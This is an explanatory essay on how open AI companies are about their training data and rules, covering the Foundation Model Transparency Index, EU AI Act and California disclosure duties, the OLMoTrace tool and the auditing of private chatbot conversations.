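Companies are most open about their rules and least open about the materials they use to train models to follow them. Anyone can read OpenAI's Model Spec and test whether ChatGPT follows it. If it doesn't, they can't see the training examples that staff wrote from the document or check whether annotators received different instructions.

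### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of what companies disclose is an annual scorecard run mainly by researchers at American universities. It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which was still the latest when Exame covered it in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*).

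The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build it, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its use and the company's rules. A company gets a point for each question on which it has published enough information. Two researchers score every answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies can then challenge their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

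Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports. The team compiled the other six from public documents, partly with the help of an AI agent. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The table shows the points that IBM and six chatbot developers earned in four areas that are relevant to tracing a behaviour.

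| Company | Total (of 100) | How it got the data (of 12) | What the data contains (of 5) | Rules for the model's behaviour (of 4) | Rules for users (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
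| Average of all 13 | 41 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Data is the weakest area, as it was in 2023 and 2024. Eight companies scored zero for describing what their data contains. They didn't publish its size or its mix of languages and subjects, give any third party access to it, or describe it well enough for someone to rebuild it. Only IBM named the sources it had licensed. Wan and colleagues also found that Google, Meta, Amazon and others don't explain in their privacy policies whether they remove a person's data from their training data when that person asks for deletion.

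IBM's lead over the other companies shows that disclosure is possible, but IBM sells mainly to businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more about a model because they take on its risks when they build on it. Individual users have no such leverage, and King and colleagues saw the same imbalance in the terms for training models on users' chats.

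The average fell from 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31. The scores for the two years aren't directly comparable, because the researchers kept only nine questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made many of the others stricter. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld them in 2025. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

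The score measures what a company publishes, so a company could earn points for candidly describing bad practices. Every question counts equally, so naming the supplier of computing power earns as many points as publishing the instructions for annotators. None of the 100 questions covers the threshold at which a safety filter acts. In the 2025 edition, the team replaced its questions on whether a company justifies its enforcement decisions and allows appeals. The new ones cover how often the company enforces its rules and whether those rules vary by region, so a high score doesn't show whether a user can appeal a wrongly closed account.

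### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering corrections and imposing fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

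The summary has to follow a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". Providers list their main public datasets, describe their crawlers, and state whether they used licensed data, users' data or text generated by other models. They must also name the top 10% of crawled domains by volume, though smaller companies can list fewer. They report the amount of text by choosing one of three bands, the middle of which runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

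The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the summary can give less detail about licensed data, and that providers must publish it on their website and wherever else they distribute the model, no later than the model's EU release. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs.

For the first year, leading companies largely ignored the duty to publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reported in March that they could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They graded the five they found and passed all but the one for Microsoft's Phi. Several came from small teams, which weakens the argument that the work is too burdensome.

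By the time enforcement began, more companies had published summaries, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, needed "lots of manual effort" to find them, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, and the researchers found some of the others by accident. The lab's list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, showed no summary for several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and several versions of Gemini. Summaries for these models may still exist, but they aren't informing the public if experienced researchers couldn't find them. Pandit belongs to the lab, so the March assessment and the later count are not independent of each other.

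In late August 2026 the AI Office used its new investigatory powers for the first time. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined its informal talks on compliance. A separate set of requests concerned safety and security. A request does not establish that a company broke the law. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that on 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies and had not named the companies.

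The people whose words are in the data have little part in this process. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the Commission's public complaints tool excludes the duties of model providers, so a widower who posted on a bereavement forum can't use it to report a missing summary. Companies that build on a model and insiders each have their own complaints channel. The Commission could open the tool to anyone whose data a model may contain, though it would need a way to handle many similar complaints.

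California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially changed since 2022 and made available to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the collection period, and whether the company bought or licensed the data. They must also state whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work. This requirement is more direct than anything in the EU template, but a developer can meet it by answering "yes". The law provides no standard form and no penalty of its own.

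### What a good summary leaves out

Blankvoort and colleagues gave their highest grades to the summary for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI initiative. But the template it follows limits what even a good summary can tell the people who need it.

The widower wants to know whether a model was trained on his post from 2012. A summary can show him whether his forum's domain was among the largest sources. A provider that crawled ten million domains would name one million of them, and a small bereavement forum is likely to be among the nine million left out. Even if he found the forum on the list, he wouldn't know whether the crawler had collected his page or whether the provider had later filtered it out.

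An auditor investigating the limerick needs to know which texts and feedback examples mention the Thai monarchy, and what the annotators saw when they judged them. The template covers kinds of data and rough amounts, but not the annotators' instructions, their countries or how often they disagreed.

Blankvoort and colleagues argue that summaries can still help publishers check whether companies respected their wishes, and help privacy regulators spot sources likely to contain sensitive data. For example, a regulator that sees a health forum on the list can ask the company about it. Maynard, who collects the summaries on a personal blog, thinks that the format prevents any one of them from revealing much and that their value lies in comparing them.

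### Why open weights are not open data

Apertus, Switzerland's national model, is unusual because outsiders don't have to rely on its summary. The Swiss consortium behind it released its weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Most models that companies call "open" come with much less. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for in an open AI system. The recipe is an account detailed enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent model, and it need not include the data itself.

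Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, adjust it and study its internal calculations, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama. But the weights don't contain a list of the model's training text, and many different collections of text could have produced similar weights. A researcher with the weights of Llama 4 Maverick can confirm that it refuses to criticise certain governments, and can perhaps find which internal features are active when it does, but can't look up the training examples that led it to refuse.

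In the index, developers that release weights scored higher on average than those that don't, but Wan and colleagues found that the open-weight developers fell into two very different groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged about 30. IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to release its training code. Stanford's broader 2026 AI Index also found that most notable models come without their training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

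### Tracing an answer to its training text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that compares a model's answer with that data. If the mother who asked about paracetamol had used an OLMo model, and its answer had included the sentence "Your child may seem well at first," OLMoTrace would have handled the answer in four steps.

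1. It looks for every run of words in the answer that also appears, word for word, in the training data. The data holds more than four trillion tokens, too many to read through each time, so the tool uses an index that lists every position in the text in alphabetical order. Each comparison halves the positions left to search, so finding a phrase takes about 42 comparisons.
2. It keeps the longest matches and drops any that lie inside a longer one or run across the end of a sentence.
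3. It picks out the most distinctive matches, using how common each word is in the training data:

   score = frequency of word 1 × frequency of word 2 × … × frequency of the last word

The tool keeps the phrases with the lowest scores, which favours long and unusual ones. For example, a three-word phrase whose words each make up one word in 50 scores 0.000008, while a six-word phrase whose words each make up one in 1,000 scores more than a trillion times lower. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how closely they relate to the conversation.

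The mother might find the sentence in a hospital leaflet, or only in an argument on a parenting forum. Either result would help her decide how far to trust the answer. A match shows that the wording was in the training data, which no outsider can confirm for ChatGPT.

A match between an answer and a training document doesn't show that the document caused the answer, and the matching tool's developers warn against reading it that way. The model may have learned the point from thousands of pages that word it differently and so wouldn't match. It may also have produced an ordinary sentence that happens to appear somewhere in four trillion tokens of training data. To show cause, a researcher would have to retrain the model without the document, and removing a single page would almost certainly leave the answer unchanged.

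Researchers can more easily test the effect of a whole category of data. Chehbouni and colleagues did this by removing prompts with identity terms from Anthropic's feedback data. With a fully open model, a team could remove all refusals on political subjects from the feedback data, repeat only the feedback stage of training, and ask for the limerick again. If the model then wrote it, the removed data would be a likely cause of the earlier refusal. OLMoTrace could help the team choose what to remove, because it also searches data from the later stages of training, where a stock refusal would probably have matches.

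### The reasons for secrecy

Companies have understandable reasons for not publishing everything, but each reason covers less than they keep secret.

Competition is the most obvious reason companies withhold details of their training data. A company that has spent millions learning how to select and clean text doesn't want to give the method to its rivals. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage openness, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one. The method may well be a legitimate trade secret, but the case for withholding a list of crawled websites is weaker, since any competitor can crawl the same web. The wish to avoid lawsuits explains a company's silence but doesn't justify it to the public, because the people denied the information include those who may have a claim. IBM disclosed even the cost of one of its models, about $10 million, though it probably has less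 to lose than OpenAI because fewer rivals want to copy its models.

Confidential inspection would address much of this concern, because inspectors could check a company's claims without passing its methods to competitors. The AI Office can require a provider to hand over documentation and, if that isn't enough, evaluate the model itself. The public would then depend on the inspectors, so the Office would need to publish its conclusions even when it withheld the evidence.

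Privacy is a stronger reason not to publish the data, because publication would expose the people in it a second time. An ordinary search engine over the training data would have the same problem, since a stranger could type in the widower's name and read everything he wrote about his wife's death. A narrower tool could let him paste in a long passage of his own and learn only whether it was in the data. Someone who didn't already have the text would learn almost nothing. The provider would need to require long passages and limit repeated attempts, or people could guess at a missing detail, such as an address, until the tool confirmed it. The tool would miss a post that the provider had edited or cut short, but he would still learn far more from it than from a list of domains.

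The third reason is that someone who knows exactly what a filter looks for can more easily avoid it. That is a good argument for keeping a classifier's internal details private, and perhaps its thresholds. It doesn't apply to the written policy, since OpenAI already publishes samples. It doesn't apply to error rates either, since a provider could publish the share of harmless messages its filter blocks in each language, or among messages that mention a particular group, without helping anyone get past it. Hartmann and colleagues had to send millions of queries to estimate such figures from outside. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason to withhold other information, yet both disclose how they protect their models from theft, so general descriptions evidently don't defeat the protection.

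### Conversations that nobody else can see

Even complete records of how a company built its chatbot would not show what happens when people use it. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, argues that chatbots are harder to audit than social networks because people's conversations with them are private.

Chatbots are in one respect easier to study than social media feeds. The Oversight Board could put the same request to ten models, whereas a feed depends on each account's history. But such tests miss much of what shapes an ordinary conversation, including filters, stored memories and unannounced switches between models. Auditors who send test questions can see how a model can behave, but not how often users encounter that behaviour.

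Belli's account of social media suggests that researchers can lose access when it depends on a company's goodwill. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on its networks. In Europe, the Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal route to large platforms' public and private data to study risks to society. Belli, who worked on that process, sees no equivalent safeguard for chatbots, since the AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, rely mostly on companies testing themselves. The company chooses the method, decides what counts as harm and publishes the result without outside confirmation. He contrasts this with food, where the law defines what is safe and public authorities take samples.

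Inspecting conversations, unlike inspecting food, can intrude on people's privacy, because an auditor may read about someone's abortion. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs doesn't, and that the law in this area is less developed than the technology. Chats donated by users avoid only part of the problem, because they often describe other people.

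Auditors may not need to read most chats, since Anthropic's researchers used a model's ratings and summaries of groups of conversations. A vetted outside team could write the definitions, run the same kind of analysis on a company's own computers and take away only totals. It would still need a small sample of conversations, from users who had agreed, to check that the ratings were accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic could start with their figures on users in distress, so that the public could compare them.
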